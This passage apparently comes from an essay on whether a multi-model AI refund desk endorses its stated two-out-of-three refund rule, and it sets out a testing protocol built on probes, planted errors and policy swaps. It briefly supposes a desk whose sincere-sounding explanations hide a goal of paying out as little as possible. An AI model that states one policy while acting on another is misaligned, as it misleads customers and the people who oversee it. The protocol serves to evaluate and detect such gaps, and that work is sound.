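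Endorsement doesn't require synergy either. Ten identical copies of a model could all read the same policy, check decisions against it and correct the errors. Their contributions would be almost entirely redundant, but the system could meet the definition of an endorsed policy.

A system can also pass the test of prediction from a single goal without endorsing a policy. The actor-critic pair, for example, pursues reward without stating or defending any policy. But the test can count against endorsement. If a desk promises generous refunds, but the goal that best predicts its decisions under intervention is to pay out as little as possible, then it does not endorse its stated policy, even if its explanations sound sincere.

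### A protocol for the refund desk

To find out whether the refund desk endorses its two-out-of-three rule, and whether any of its models represents that rule, a tester needs to examine the desk's parts, the desk as a whole and how it responds to its own errors. The tester first writes down the policy, decides what will count as a departure from it, and lists every learned model in the system, including the writer and any classifier.

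The tester first questions each component alone, in new conversations, both with and without the instructions it has at the desk. The questions should be worded in several ways, and some should describe a rule the shop does not have, to check whether the model can distinguish the real rule from other plausible ones. The writer will probably state the policy correctly, so the remaining question is whether any component follows or encodes it.

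To find out whether a component follows the policy, the tester gives it the same forms as the whole desk and compares the decisions. The forms should cover all eight combinations of the three conditions, with several examples of each. A voter that sees only one field agrees with the desk on six of the eight combinations, so only the other two can show whether it follows the rule. The tester then repeats the comparison with each component shown the whole form. A model that fails with its usual input but succeeds with the whole form can apply the policy but normally lacks the information to do so.

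At this stage the tester can also apply the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, for example by changing the cost of a wrong refund and telling the desk about the change. A model that treats the desk as one agent should predict the desk's new decisions better than a direct statistical forecast from the same data that assumes no goal. This forecast is a harder baseline to beat than the one in the voting simulation.

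Looking for an internal encoding requires access to the models' weights, which the shop won't have if it rents models from another company. With access, the tester can train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read a fact from a model's internal activity. But a probe that finds the three conditions separately can add them up and check whether the total is at least two, so the tester may wrongly credit the model with a two-out-of-three rule that the probe computed. One safeguard is to alter the activity that supposedly encodes the rule and see whether the model's decisions change as the rule predicts. This corresponds to *use*, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. If the probe finds nothing, the model may still encode the policy in a form that the probe can't read.

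Finally, the tester plants departures from the policy without telling the desk. In some cases the tester changes the vote count, so that the desk refuses a customer with two votes in favour. In others the tester makes a voter misread a date. The desk should notice the error, reverse the decision and explain the correction to the customer. The tester must also mix in untouched cases, because a desk that reverses every decision would also catch every error. The shop's staff should stay out of the process, or their corrections will look like the desk's. If the desk corrects none of 60 planted errors, it probably corrects fewer than 5% of such errors overall.

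The tester should also replace the stored policy with a stricter one that requires all three conditions. If the replies change but the decisions don't, the policy governs only what the desk writes. The tester should check the desk's stated reasons in a similar way. If the desk says that two independent signs make fraud unlikely, it should be more careful when both signs come from a single doctored photograph.

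If the desk corrects itself, the tester switches off one component at a time to find out which ones the correction depends on. The table shows the expected results for three possible designs, with each model reading only its usual input.

| Design | Can a model state the rule? | Can a model follow it alone? | Does the desk correct planted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, count and writer | Yes, the writer | No | No |
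| The same, with a model that reviews each form and decision | Yes, the writer and the reviewer | Yes, the reviewer | Yes |
| The same as the first, with models that reread one field each and code that recounts | Yes, the writer | No | Yes |

In the last design, the desk corrects its decisions even though none of its models could follow the policy alone. A defender of the developer view would reply that the developer wrote the recount and so decided in advance what the desk would correct. The tester can test this reply by planting conflicts that nobody wrote a check for, such as a ruling on emailed receipts that contradicts one from six months earlier.
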